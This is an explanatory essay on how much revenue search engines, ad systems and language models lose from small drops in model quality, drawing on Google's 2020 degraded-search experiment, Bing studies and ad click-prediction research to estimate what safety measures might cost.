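# How much revenue depends on small differences in model quality, and what safety measures can cost

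## How a loss of quality becomes a loss of revenue

Search engines, advertising systems, recommendation feeds and language models (programs that write text and code on request) all earn money by predicting what a person wants. The companies behind them sometimes add safety measures, such as a filter on dangerous requests, a limit on the personal data an ad system may use, or a ranking change that moves harmful posts down the page. Some of these measures do no harm to the product that a customer would notice. Others make it slightly worse, and the company then has to weigh safety against the possible loss of sales.

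Suppose a new filter makes a language model safer but lowers its score on a test of answer quality from 80 points to 77. The company could lose almost none of its sales or more than half of them, depending on the market.

Marginal model quality means a small difference in how well a model does its job, such as one point on a quality score. The safety cost of the filter is any loss of quality, speed, computing power or sales it causes, plus any delay to release. AI researchers also call this the alignment tax or safety tax. Quality sensitivity is the percentage change in revenue that follows a given change in quality. If the three lost points reduce revenue by 1.5%, the sensitivity is 0.5% per point. A point means something different on each quality score, so a sensitivity calculated for one score does not apply to another.

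Companies usually measure such effects with an A/B test, an experiment that shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change in the product. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms.

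### Four routes from quality to revenue

A company's revenue is its number of customers, times the uses per customer, times the revenue per use. Lower quality can reduce that product by four routes:

- Less value per use: each search, ad or answer brings in less, for example because fewer people click the ad.
- Less use per customer: people stay, but come back less often.
- Customers who leave: they switch to a rival or give the product up.
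- A lower price: the company holds on to its customers by charging them less.

In search, the second route seems to dominate, at least over the first weeks. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, describe a 47-day A/B test from early 2011 with 2.2 million users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. One group got an older ranking algorithm, about 3 points worse on NDCG, a score that compares the order of the results with human ratings of their relevance. Over the experiment these users searched on 4.500 days on average, against 4.515 in the other group, a drop of 0.335%. The span between a user's first and last active day stayed the same, at around 11 days, so there was no sign of more people abandoning the search engine. That comes to roughly 0.1% less use per point. (Google ran its own experiment with worse results in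 2020.)

The effect was small on average but larger for a few people. Most users look only at the top three results, and for many queries the old algorithm left those unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore selected about 5,000 users who had seen at least one badly degraded result and compared them with similar users in the other group. The affected users' daily sessions fell by about 5% in the first days and by as much as 20% at the worst point.

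Advertising systems lose revenue mainly through the first route. The platform earns when someone clicks, so a model that matches ads to people less well brings in less per ad. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on Facebook with 1,810 users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones, and ad clicks fell sharply. For others, it hid 82% of the ads, and time on Facebook rose by only 6%. Users evidently care little about how many ads they see, so slightly worse ads are unlikely to drive many of them away. But long-run engagement also fell without targeting, so advertising systems can lose revenue through the second route too. Removing targeting altogether is a much bigger change than a loss of three points.

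Feeds are closer to search. A user who finds the feed a little duller can scroll for less time without deciding to leave, and the platform has less attention to sell to advertisers. According to Sigerson and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style.

For language models, the third and fourth routes matter most. Developers pay by the token, which is roughly a word or part of one, and they can move to another supplier. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The leading model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. More than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put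 over 90% of their usage into one. A firm that switches is therefore likely to move nearly all of its spending.

Open-weight models put pressure on prices. Anyone can download their parameters, so many companies can run and sell them. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes the best response for the owner of a closed model, which is to keep the high-value users, let the low-value users go, and lower prices for those in the middle. A loss of quality would presumably move more customers into that middle group. Despite the price gap, open models had less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so many buyers were paying for something that the benchmarks do not measure. This gives a closed model some protection against a small drop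 in its score.

When a consumer who pays a flat monthly fee uses the chatbot less, the company loses no revenue until that subscriber cancels or moves to a cheaper plan.

### The logit model of market share

Economists often describe the choice between competing suppliers with a logit model. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applies a model of this family to chatbots and counts a 1994 paper by Berry among the founding works of the approach. Each buyer attaches a value to each supplier. Part of that value comes from quality and is the same for everyone; the rest is personal taste or chance, which the model treats as random. The buyer picks the supplier with the highest total. With a standard assumption about the random part (a "type I extreme value" distribution), market shares follow a short formula:

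s_i = exp(b·q_i) / sum of exp(b·q_j) over all firms j

Here s_i is the market share of firm i, and q_i is the quality of its product in points. The sum in the denominator runs over every firm in the market, including firm i. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter b measures how strongly buyers respond to one point of quality. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) uses 1/μ in place of b, where μ measures how much the products differ in ways other than quality. If two products are nearly identical in those other ways, μ is small and b is large, so a slight edge in quality wins most of the market. When buyers have strong personal reasons to prefer one product or the other, b is small.

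How much a firm's sales fall when it loses quality depends heavily on b. In an invented example, two firms have equal quality and 50% of the market each, and then one loses 3 points of quality. Market shares depend only on the gap in quality, so the weaker firm's share becomes 1 / (1 + exp(3b)). With b = 0.05, its share falls to about 46%, a loss of roughly 7.5% of its sales. With b = 0.5, its share falls to about 18%, a loss of almost two thirds of its sales. If both firms lose 3 points, the gap stays at zero and the shares do not change, whatever the value of b. Models of racing developers depend on this difference between a loss that one firm bears alone and a loss that all of them bear.

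For small changes, a firm loses about b × (1 − s) of its sales per point, so a dominant firm loses a smaller fraction of its sales. A firm that starts with 90% of the market and loses 3 points at b = 0.05 drops to 88.6%, a loss of 1.6% of its sales. Buyers can also choose to buy nothing. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI firms, accounts for this option by adding 1 to the denominator. Suppose that two firms and this outside option each start with a third of potential buyers, again with b = 0.05. If one firm loses 3 points alone, its share falls from 33.3% to 30.1%. If both lose 3 points, each falls to 31.6%, because some buyers leave the market.

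*The Inference Bottleneck* also subtracts price from quality in each buyer's valuation, which connects the third route with the fourth. A firm whose product gets worse can accept the smaller share or cut its price until buyers are indifferent again.

Estimates of b for language models are scarce. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. An answer from a model that scored ten points higher on an index of benchmark scores had a 53% chance of beating an otherwise identical answer. This implies a b of about 0.012 per point, so losing three points would reduce a firm's share from 50% to 49.1%.

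This estimate is probably too low as a guide to market share. It holds the accuracy and style of the answer fixed, but better models win partly because they are more accurate. A simpler version of the analysis suggests that counting differences in accuracy and style would roughly double the figure. Single votes are also a noisy measure of model quality, because differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. A firm that tests two suppliers on thousands of requests averages out much of that noise, so its choice should depend more on quality than a single vote does. Switching costs, meaning the effort or expense of changing suppliers, make the choice depend less on quality. The link between benchmark scores and votes is a correlation, and Fradkin and colleagues do not present it as causal.

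### From lost revenue to lost profit

A company with $100 of revenue and a 40% profit margin has $60 of costs and $40 of profit. If its costs are fixed, a 5% loss of revenue cuts profit from $40 to $35, or by 12.5%. With fixed costs, the percentage loss of profit is the percentage loss of revenue divided by the margin, so at a 10% margin the same 5% loss would halve profit. The firm in the example above that lost 7.5% of its sales at b = 0.05 would lose nearly 19% of its profit at a 40% margin.

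In reality, some costs fall when sales fall. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) separates the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many tokens the company sells, from the cost of serving it, which grows with every token. Suppose serving accounts for $30 of the $60 in costs. If customers take 5% of their business elsewhere, the company loses $5 in revenue but saves $1.50 in serving costs, so profit falls by $3.50, or 8.75%. If the company instead loses the $5 by cutting prices, it still has to serve every token, and profit falls by the full 12.5%. A dollar of revenue lost through price cuts, the fourth route, therefore reduces profit more than a dollar lost through the second or third.

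These calculations help to establish whether a company could survive the cost of a safety measure, but not whether it would agree to the measure. A cost is survivable if the company could bear it and stay in business and competitive, and accepted if the company has chosen to bear it. The largest cost a company would accept can be far below the largest it could survive. For example, the company with the 40% margin would still be comfortably profitable after losing 1% of its revenue, but its managers may well refuse to take that loss.

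Small losses matter partly because improvements are hard to find. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that single experiments at Bing often changed annual revenue by millions of dollars. A 1% loss from a safety measure could cancel much of the gain from such work. But the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that measured effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision, along with judgments about benefits and drawbacks that the metrics leave out.

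*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and that this was good for the business. Showing more ads can appear to raise revenue in short tests, but Google's longer studies had found that people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore ads. Because the cost Google accepted turned out not to be one, the case is weaker evidence about what a company will do when a measure keeps costing it money.

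### What a short A/B test can miss

By the third day of the Bing experiment, sessions per user had risen in the group with worse results, so the experiment would have looked like a success. Sessions then declined, but the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Song and colleagues attribute this to people first working harder to find what they needed, then gradually losing confidence and coming back less.

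Usage and revenue can also rise when quality falls, so a company that judged changes by those figures alone could choose the worse version of its product. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked good next to the results.

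The same paper splits the number of queries in a month into three factors: users, sessions per user and queries per session. It explains that an A/B test cannot measure a change in the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. People who never try the product because its reputation has worsened appear in neither group. Analysts can also miss departures if they look only at the users who remain, since clicks per active user may hold steady while the number of active users falls. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) sets out to correct this problem. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that because these tests assign users at random, they reveal little about how advertisers would react.

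Tests can also be too short to measure the full effect of a change. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, but Sigerson and colleagues report that a ranking change on social media can take around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up along a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it.

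Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and the workshop's experts regarded reversals from gain to loss as rare. But reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, and many safety measures are of this kind. Three months after YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A short test can thus overstate the cost of a safety measure, just as it can understate the harm from a worse ranking algorithm.

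Longer experiments help, although they are slow and expensive. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a Google design in which two groups of users see different versions, usually for about three months, and then both get the same version. Any difference that remains must come from habits the users picked up earlier. Because these studies take so long, even Google had few to learn from.

### Average revenue and the last point of quality

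Estimating how much revenue a loss of quality costs takes experiments, because dividing revenue by the quality score gives only the average revenue per point. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a score of 80 earns an average of $125 million per point, but if the filter lowers the score by three points, the company won't necessarily lose $375 million. Those last three points may be worth more or less than the average.

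Hao and Merrill's theory shows the error. Each buyer has a quality threshold and pays for the model only if it meets that threshold. If quality falls from 80 to 77, the only buyers who leave are those whose thresholds lie between 77 and 80. They may be hardly any of the customers or most of them, and total revenue before the fall would be the same either way.

In the Arena votes, most of the value of accuracy came from avoiding bad answers, and the last step up to perfection added comparatively little. With everything else equal, the average user preferred an answer with a perfect accuracy score of 10 to one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time, but preferred a 7 to a 3 in 73% of cases.

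Buyers also differ in how much they value accuracy. The pricing theory in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) assumes that this value varies by both buyer and task. Usage data from OpenRouter are consistent with that assumption. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted role-play or translation mostly used much weaker ones. A developer that serves both groups could lose a large part of its programming business after a three-point drop without any change in its translation business.

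## Google's experiment with worse search results

The best public estimate of how much search revenue depends on quality comes from Google. In 2020, the company deliberately made its search results worse for about three months and measured the effect on revenue. Judge Amit Mehta summarised the experiment in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), his ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

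Google measures search quality with its IS ("information satisfaction") score, which is based on people's ratings of its results. For the experiment, it weakened some of the main parts of its ranking system, including Navboost, which uses data on what earlier users clicked. The score fell by 1 point. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index completely would lower the score by about half a point, or about half as much as the experiment did. Global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%.

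Google's search revenue was $63.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook* (Otto, 2026). The same percentage loss would have cost Google about $420 million to $620 million in that quarter, or $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion over four quarters of that size. The loss over an actual year would be somewhat lower, because the fourth quarter includes the Christmas season. Google's gross margin on search ranged from 76% to 82% between 2014 and 2021, so most of the lost revenue would also be lost profit.

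In 2019, Google's finance team used a 2016 study to estimate how much extra annual revenue a gain of 0.1 IS points would bring. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) quotes an internal document with the estimate, but the amount is blacked out in the public version. If the 2020 result applied equally to small gains, 0.1 points would be worth around $170 million to $250 million a year at the revenue of late 2025.

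### Disagreement about what the figure means

Mehta concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue, and he treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power. A company that can raise prices whenever it likes has monopoly power, and he reasoned that one that can lower quality without worrying about its customers does too. Google had also admitted that when it changes its product, it does not consider whether users will go to other specific search providers. However, Mehta called the plaintiffs' direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's market share and the barriers that keep rivals out.

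At one point, he wrote that the study showed Google "would not lose search revenue" after such a cut in quality. That claim is stronger than the figures support. A loss of around $2 billion a year is small for Google, but many companies would reorganise to avoid losing that much.

Ryan Moulton, the Google engineer who set up the experiments, disputed the court's reading in a series of posts that Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, collected in 2025. Moulton said that the numbers are big and that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse. Moulton also argued that dividing one very noisy measurement by another understates the true effect. This familiar statistical problem arises when random error makes some changes in quality look larger than they were, so the effect per point comes out too small. The real sensitivity could therefore be higher than 0.66% to 0.99% per point,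 but Moulton gave no corrected figure and, as a member of the search team, had never seen the effect on ad revenue.

The estimate also covers only a fairly small change. Nayak warned that the relationship might not stay linear, and that Google might lose a lot more traffic if it made search much worse. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that a ten-point loss would cost ten times as much, or 7% to 10% of revenue.

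### More clicks on ads

Revenue may have held up partly because poor results push people towards the ads. Kohavi and colleagues described the extreme case, a bug at Bing that raised revenue. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues found the same mechanism in a randomised experiment, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They used a browser extension to reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page of Bing, so the worst came first. The click-through rate on ordinary results fell from 34% to 27%, while the rate on ads rose from 1.7% to 3.6%.

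Google's figure could therefore combine a larger loss of searches with a gain in ad clicks per search. The gain might not last, since people who click an ad only because the results are bad may learn to ignore ads, as people did in the studies by Hohnhold and colleagues. The 2020 experiment ran about as long as those studies, but Mehta's summary gives a single range for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the loss was still growing at the end.

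### The effect of removing European news

The cost of a quality loss also depends on which searches it affects. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Google removed European news publishers from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. The experiment covered 13,409 web domains and lasted 11 weeks (Liu, 2025, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*). In the last four weeks, 0.77% fewer people used Google's web search on a given day than in the control group. Search ad revenue was 0.02% higher (95% confidence interval −0.48% to +0.52%).

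People searched less, but Google lost no measurable search revenue, probably because the missing searches earned little. About 80% of Google queries in January 2020 showed no ads, according to the US Department of Justice, and news queries are rarely commercial. The only clear loss was in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, where revenue fell by 2.03%.

Google had an interest in this result, because it negotiates with publishers over what to pay for news. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) notes that the consultancy Coalfire later confirmed that Google had set up and run the experiment accurately and done the calculations correctly. The critics quoted in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts* (Maher, 2025) mostly questioned the interpretation. Nobody told the users that news was missing, so they had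 no reason to look for it elsewhere. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer in a case against Google on behalf of UK publishers, argued that users not switching over ten weeks merely confirms Google's monopoly. David Buttle, a media consultant, thought that counting daily users instead of searches probably understated the effect, since someone who searches half as often can still count as a daily user.

These are fair objections to the claim that news has no value to Google. They matter less for a company estimating the cost of a safety measure, because users would often not be told about the measure either. A filter on instructions for making weapons would mostly affect searches without ads, so it could cost almost no revenue even if some users noticed it. A limit on the use of people's search history would also affect shopping searches, so the 2020 experiment is the better guide to its cost.

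### Why users stay with a search engine

Allcott and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why Google's market share is so large. In March and April 2024, they recruited 2,354 people in the United States who searched on a desktop or laptop computer and agreed to install the extension. Nearly all of them used Google. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension for two months.

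One group only had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for changing it. Just 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, so the effort of switching was not what kept them with Google. The researchers offered other Google users money to use Bing for two weeks. Paying $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it to 74%. Many people are thus close to indifferent between the two, though about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25.

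After the two weeks, the participants had to choose again, this time without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing. When the researchers asked people who stayed why they had done so, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Google users had evidently been underestimating Bing, which most of them never tried.

Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Two months later, those who switched still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice of search engine. In their model, Bing's share of the US desktop market would rise from 11% to 24% if users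 had correct beliefs about quality, paid attention to the choice and could switch without effort.

The researchers also tested whether worse results drive people away. They randomly assigned about half of the Google users in the $10 group to see Bing's results in reverse order. These users rated Bing's quality noticeably lower than the others. But when they could later choose freely, Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could be zero or a loss of up to about 9 points.

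Among people who had been paid to try Bing and saw its results in the normal order, Bing kept roughly 35% of searches. A loss of 3.4 points would be about a tenth of those searches, and a loss of 9 points about a quarter. But reversing every page of results is a drastic change. Nobody has published how many IS points a search engine would lose from it, and few safety measures would make a search engine that much worse.

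Google's spending is consistent with this. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Losing one IS point would have cost it about $1 billion to $1.4 billion at that year's revenue. Google had also estimated how much revenue it would lose without the default position in Safari, Apple's browser. A trial slide from the US Department of Justice (2023) describes the expected loss as significant, but the amounts are blacked out.

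### Does the low sensitivity come from Google's dominance?

This result may be specific to Google, and a search engine with real competition might lose far more from the same drop in quality. The logit model gives a rough idea of how much more. In that model, a firm with market share s loses about b × (1 − s) of its sales per point of quality, where b is how sensitive customers are to quality. Google had 89.2% of US searches in 2020. If its entire loss of 0.66% to 0.99% came from people switching to other search engines, b would be about 0.06 to 0.09. Bing, with 5.5% of the market, would then lose 6% to 9% of its revenue per point.

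That calculation is probably too pessimistic for Bing. If people respond to worse results by searching less but stay with the same search engine, both companies lose a similar percentage, almost regardless of market share. Song and colleagues saw this at Bing in 2011, when it was also a small rival.

Better quality does not win many users either. Mehta found that Bing's results on desktop computers were about as good as Google's, yet Google still had roughly 84% of desktop searches. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, testified that on mobile "no amount of investment" would gain Bing any share unless it first found a way to reach users. Microsoft has a motive to blame Google's contracts for this, but the field experiment supports the general point that people cannot respond to the quality of an alternative they never see.

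The preferences that Allcott and colleagues measured suggest that dominance could make a company more exposed to losing users. When Google's share is high, many of its users barely prefer it, and they are the most likely to leave. If Google had already lost them, its remaining users would be harder to move. The standard logit model implies instead that dominance makes a company less exposed.

Google has behaved as if competition made quality more important. After Microsoft launched Bing in 2009, Google's *Q4 2010 CEO Report* (2010) told its board that "competition is good for Google, really!" and that search quality was improving much faster. According to the US Department of Justice, Google also launched a redesign that slightly reduced revenue. When the European Commission's ruling forced Google to let Android users choose their search engine, the company spent millions of dollars on new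 features for European countries. The plaintiffs in the case used these examples to argue that Google makes less effort without rivals. Still, the examples are hard to explain if quality never affects which search engine people use.

The low sensitivity to search quality seems to come mostly from people using default search engines that they rarely reconsider. Google's dominance probably protects it somewhat more, but no experiment has measured how much.

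A small rival could lose a great deal at once because browser and phone companies choose one default search engine for everybody, and they compare search engines much more carefully than their users do. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible for the Google deal, testified that Google had the best search engine "by far". A rival trying to win such a contract might lose it over a difference in quality that ordinary users would barely notice, and an A/B test on users would not measure that loss.

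### The effect of AI assistants

Google ran its experiment more than two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People can now ask a chatbot their questions, so they might be quicker to leave a search engine that gets worse.

ChatGPT had little visible effect on Google's search business at first. At the trial in 2023, a Google executive agreed that it "hasn't put a dent" in the company's market share. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that the new technology would make Google dance, but in court he attributed the remark to the exuberance of someone with a 3% share who hopes for 3.5%. Google's search revenue was still growing quickly at the end of 2025, up 16.7% from a year earlier.

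Growing revenue doesn't prove that users are as insensitive to worse results as before. People may have moved their factual questions to an assistant and kept using Google for shopping, which would leave most of the ad revenue in place. The European news experiment is more informative. It took place two years after ChatGPT came out, so it would have picked up people who searched less because they were asking a chatbot. The effect was still below 1% of daily users, but the experiment tested only the removal of news, and it ended in January 2025. The field experiment is also recent, but it compared only Google and Bing. A repeat of the 2020 experiment today might well give a higher figure, particularly for questions that an assistant answers well.

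Google has taken the new competition seriously. In February 2023, it announced its chatbot Bard one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on ChatGPT's technology.

### A safety measure that costs one IS point

Google could easily survive a safety measure that lowered its IS score by one point. At its growth rate in late 2025, it would make up the lost revenue in two or three weeks.

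Whether Google would accept the cost is much less certain. The company sets a goal each year for raising its IS score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*. A team that proposed lowering the score by a whole point would be asking Google to give up ten times the gain that its finance department considered worth pricing.

Google's decisions about privacy show how such a proposal might fare. When one team wanted to copy the privacy features of DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that doesn't track its users, the senior executive Prabhakar Raghavan asked for data on how this would affect users and Google's ability to build a good search and ad system. Google also decided to keep 18 months of each user's data by default, although 74% of the people in one of its surveys wanted less than a year. A company witness said 13 months would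 have been enough to capture seasonal patterns, but it "felt like a really weird number". By choosing 18 months, Google turned down a safety measure that might have cost it very little. Mehta did not regard Google's privacy choices as proof of monopoly power, since users may prefer better results to more privacy.

For a small rival, the same measure could cost less than 1% of revenue, or as much as the 6% to 9% in the logit calculation. Bing earned a little under $12 billion in 2022, so the loss would be about $80 million to $1 billion a year. Evidence from Bing's users suggests it would be near the lower end, unless the drop in quality also made the company lose a default contract.

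Small search engines are also less able to absorb losses, because much of the cost of running one is fixed. One estimate in the court record puts research and development for a world-class search engine at $2 billion to $4 billion a year or more. That is at least a sixth of Bing's revenue, but only 1% to 2.5% of the $162 billion that Google earned from search and related products in 2022. Losing a few percent of revenue would barely affect Google, but it could remove much of a small company's profit.

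DuckDuckGo has chosen to give up information that Google uses to improve its results. It keeps no record of a user's earlier searches and has no sign-in. It handles about 2% of US searches and has stayed in business by attracting people who want that privacy. Neeva, a well-funded search start-up, closed, but its founder blamed the difficulty of getting browsers to include it even as an option.

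## Ad click prediction and Apple's tracking prompt

Google's 2020 experiment changed the ordinary search results, but search revenue comes from the ads beside them. A separate model chooses those ads by predicting how likely a person is to click on each one. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Meta have published how accurate such models are and, in a few cases, how a small gain in accuracy affected sales. In 2021, Apple cut off some of the data Meta used for its predictions, which showed how less accurate predictions affect a large ad business.

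### How an ad auction uses the prediction

Search engines mostly charge advertisers per click, so an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid. *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* (Ling, Deng and colleagues, 2017) describes how Bing runs its auction. Advertisers bid on keywords. When someone searches, the system collects the ads whose keywords match and drops the least relevant ones. A model then predicts the click-through rate of each remaining ad, and the system multiplies that rate by the advertiser's bid. The ads with the highest scores win if they clear a minimum.

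Suppose there is room for one ad. Advertiser A bids $2 per click and 3% of people would click its ad, so each showing is worth 6 cents. Advertiser B bids $1 and 5% would click, so each showing is worth 5 cents. With accurate predictions, A wins. But if the model predicts a click rate of 2.4% for A, A's estimated value is 4.8 cents and B wins. The showing then produces 5 cents of value instead of 6, so an error of 0.6 percentage points loses a sixth of the value.

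The platform loses much less than a sixth of its revenue. Bing uses a form of second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough per click to keep its place. With accurate predictions, A has to match B's score of 5 cents, so it pays $1.67 per click and the platform earns 5 cents per showing. With the error, B wins and has to match A's score of 4.8 cents, so it pays 96 cents per click and the platform earns 4.8 cents per showing. The platform's revenue falls by 0.2 cents, or 4%, which is a fifth of the lost value. Advertisers bear the other four fifths.

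A smaller error can raise revenue. If the model predicts 2.7% for A, then A scores 5.4 cents and still wins. Its price per click is B's 5 cents divided by 2.7%, or $1.85. Since 3% of people actually click, the platform earns almost 5.6 cents per showing. A is overpaying and may lower its bid once it notices.

Many advertisers on social media care less about clicks than about conversions, meaning purchases, app installs or other actions they want people to take. The platform then has to predict conversions as well as clicks. According to *MARCO*, a paper from Meta (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the standard method multiplies the predicted click-through rate by the predicted share of clicks that lead to a conversion.

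### Log loss, AUC and calibration

Engineers first test a new model offline, on records of who clicked on past ads. They mainly look at three properties.

Log loss penalises a model for being confidently wrong. If the model predicted a click with probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. For a prediction of 5%, the penalty is 3.00 after a click and 0.05 after no click. For a prediction of 10%, the penalties are 2.30 and 0.11. The log loss is the average penalty over all showings, and lower is better. Meta reports a version called normalised entropy, which divides the log loss by that of a model that predicts the average click rate for every ad.

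AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some teams instead report the shortfall from 1, which makes the same improvement look bigger. For example, a rise in AUC from 0.800 to 0.802 is a 0.25% increase in AUC but a 1% reduction in the shortfall. A "0.1% gain" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

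A model is well calibrated if, for example, ads it gives a 5% chance of a click are clicked about 5% of the time. AUC does not measure calibration. Ling and colleagues point out that halving every prediction leaves AUC unchanged, because the order of the ads stays the same. But in a real auction, fewer ads would then clear the minimum score.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still make errors that matter. Shen and colleagues found that people who tapped a button leading to the advertiser's site converted nearly four times as often as people who liked or commented on the ad. Meta's existing model predicted the same conversion rate for both kinds of click, which was too low for the first and too high for the second. These errors cancelled out, so overall calibration looked almost perfect even though ads that attracted likes were beating ads that would have sold more.

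### Why engineers chase 0.1%

A better model improves every auction it runs in. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's model for search ads handles well over 100,000 requests a second. Raising Google's search revenue by 0.1% would be worth around $250 million a year at the level of late 2025. But a 0.1% gain in accuracy does not necessarily raise revenue by 0.1%, and the early papers say little about how the two are related.

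McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described a Google model that was simple in form but had billions of coefficients. They considered a 1% reduction in the AUC shortfall large. Their best reported change, which let the model learn at a different speed for each input, reduced it by 11.2%. They wrote that small improvements can matter at Google's scale and take large amounts of data to detect, but they gave no revenue figures.

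One method in the same paper left very rare inputs out of the model, which saved 66% of the memory and increased the AUC shortfall by 0.008%. McMahan and colleagues at Google thought this worked well, but they called a loss of 0.6% significant when they compared training algorithms.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reported that a combination of decision trees and logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3%. When Bing's engineers later tried the same combination on search ads, it improved AUC by only 0.06% over their existing model, possibly because an ad's position on the page matters more in search than in a feed. An accuracy gain on one platform may not carry over to another, and the same is presumably true of a loss.

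Ling and colleagues wrote that a 0.1% improvement in accuracy would bring Bing hundreds of millions of dollars in additional earnings, but they did not explain how they arrived at this. Their own experiment suggests a much smaller figure. The best new model improved AUC by 0.40% offline and produced 1.3% more clicks in an A/B test. If the effect is proportional, a 0.1% gain in AUC would produce roughly 0.3% more clicks. Even at Bing's 2022 revenue of nearly $12 billion, that would be worth about $40 million a year if revenue rises in line with clicks. The claim may rest on a different measure of accuracy, but it looks several times too high.

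By 2022, Google's engineers regarded an improvement of more than 0.1% as significant, using a version of AUC calculated separately for each search. Anil and colleagues reported that doubling the number of hidden layers in the network improved accuracy by 0.13%, but took 36% more computing power to train the model and 10% more to run it. Changing the training objective to reward correct ranking improved accuracy by 0.81% and took about 1% more computing power to train. A safety measure that reduced accuracy by 0.13% would cancel the benefit of the bigger network, so making up for it would take about a third more computing power for training if Google had no more efficient improvement left to make.

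Differences this small are also hard to measure. When Google trained the same model twice on the same data, the two copies could be equally accurate on average and still differ by as much as 20% in their predictions for individual ads. They then picked different ads, which affected later training data. Anil and colleagues warn that an apparent gain may disappear when engineers retrain the model and put it into use. An apparent 0.1% cost from a safety measure could also disappear, or turn out to be larger.

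### From offline accuracy to sales

Offline gains in model quality often don't match live gains. At Bing, adding more layers to the network gave substantial offline gains, but the live gains were poor and unstable, so Bing kept a simpler model. By contrast, Meta's recent papers report that tiny offline gains led to large increases in advertisers' sales.

*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model that learns from long histories of what each person has viewed, clicked and bought. It reduced normalised entropy by about 0.25% on the company's main ad-ranking model and raised conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos by 4.3%. In *MARCO*, Meta predicted conversions separately for the two kinds of click. This reduced normalised entropy by 0.223% offline and raised conversions per click by 2.8% in a live experiment lasting several weeks.

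Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the offline score covers every showing of an ad, and the great majority of showings lead to no click, so an improvement in predicting what happens after a click barely changes the average. Second, an ad either wins or loses the auction, so a slightly better prediction can give the place to an ad that sells much more, as in the example with A and B.

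Meta has reported a series of such gains to advertisers and investors:

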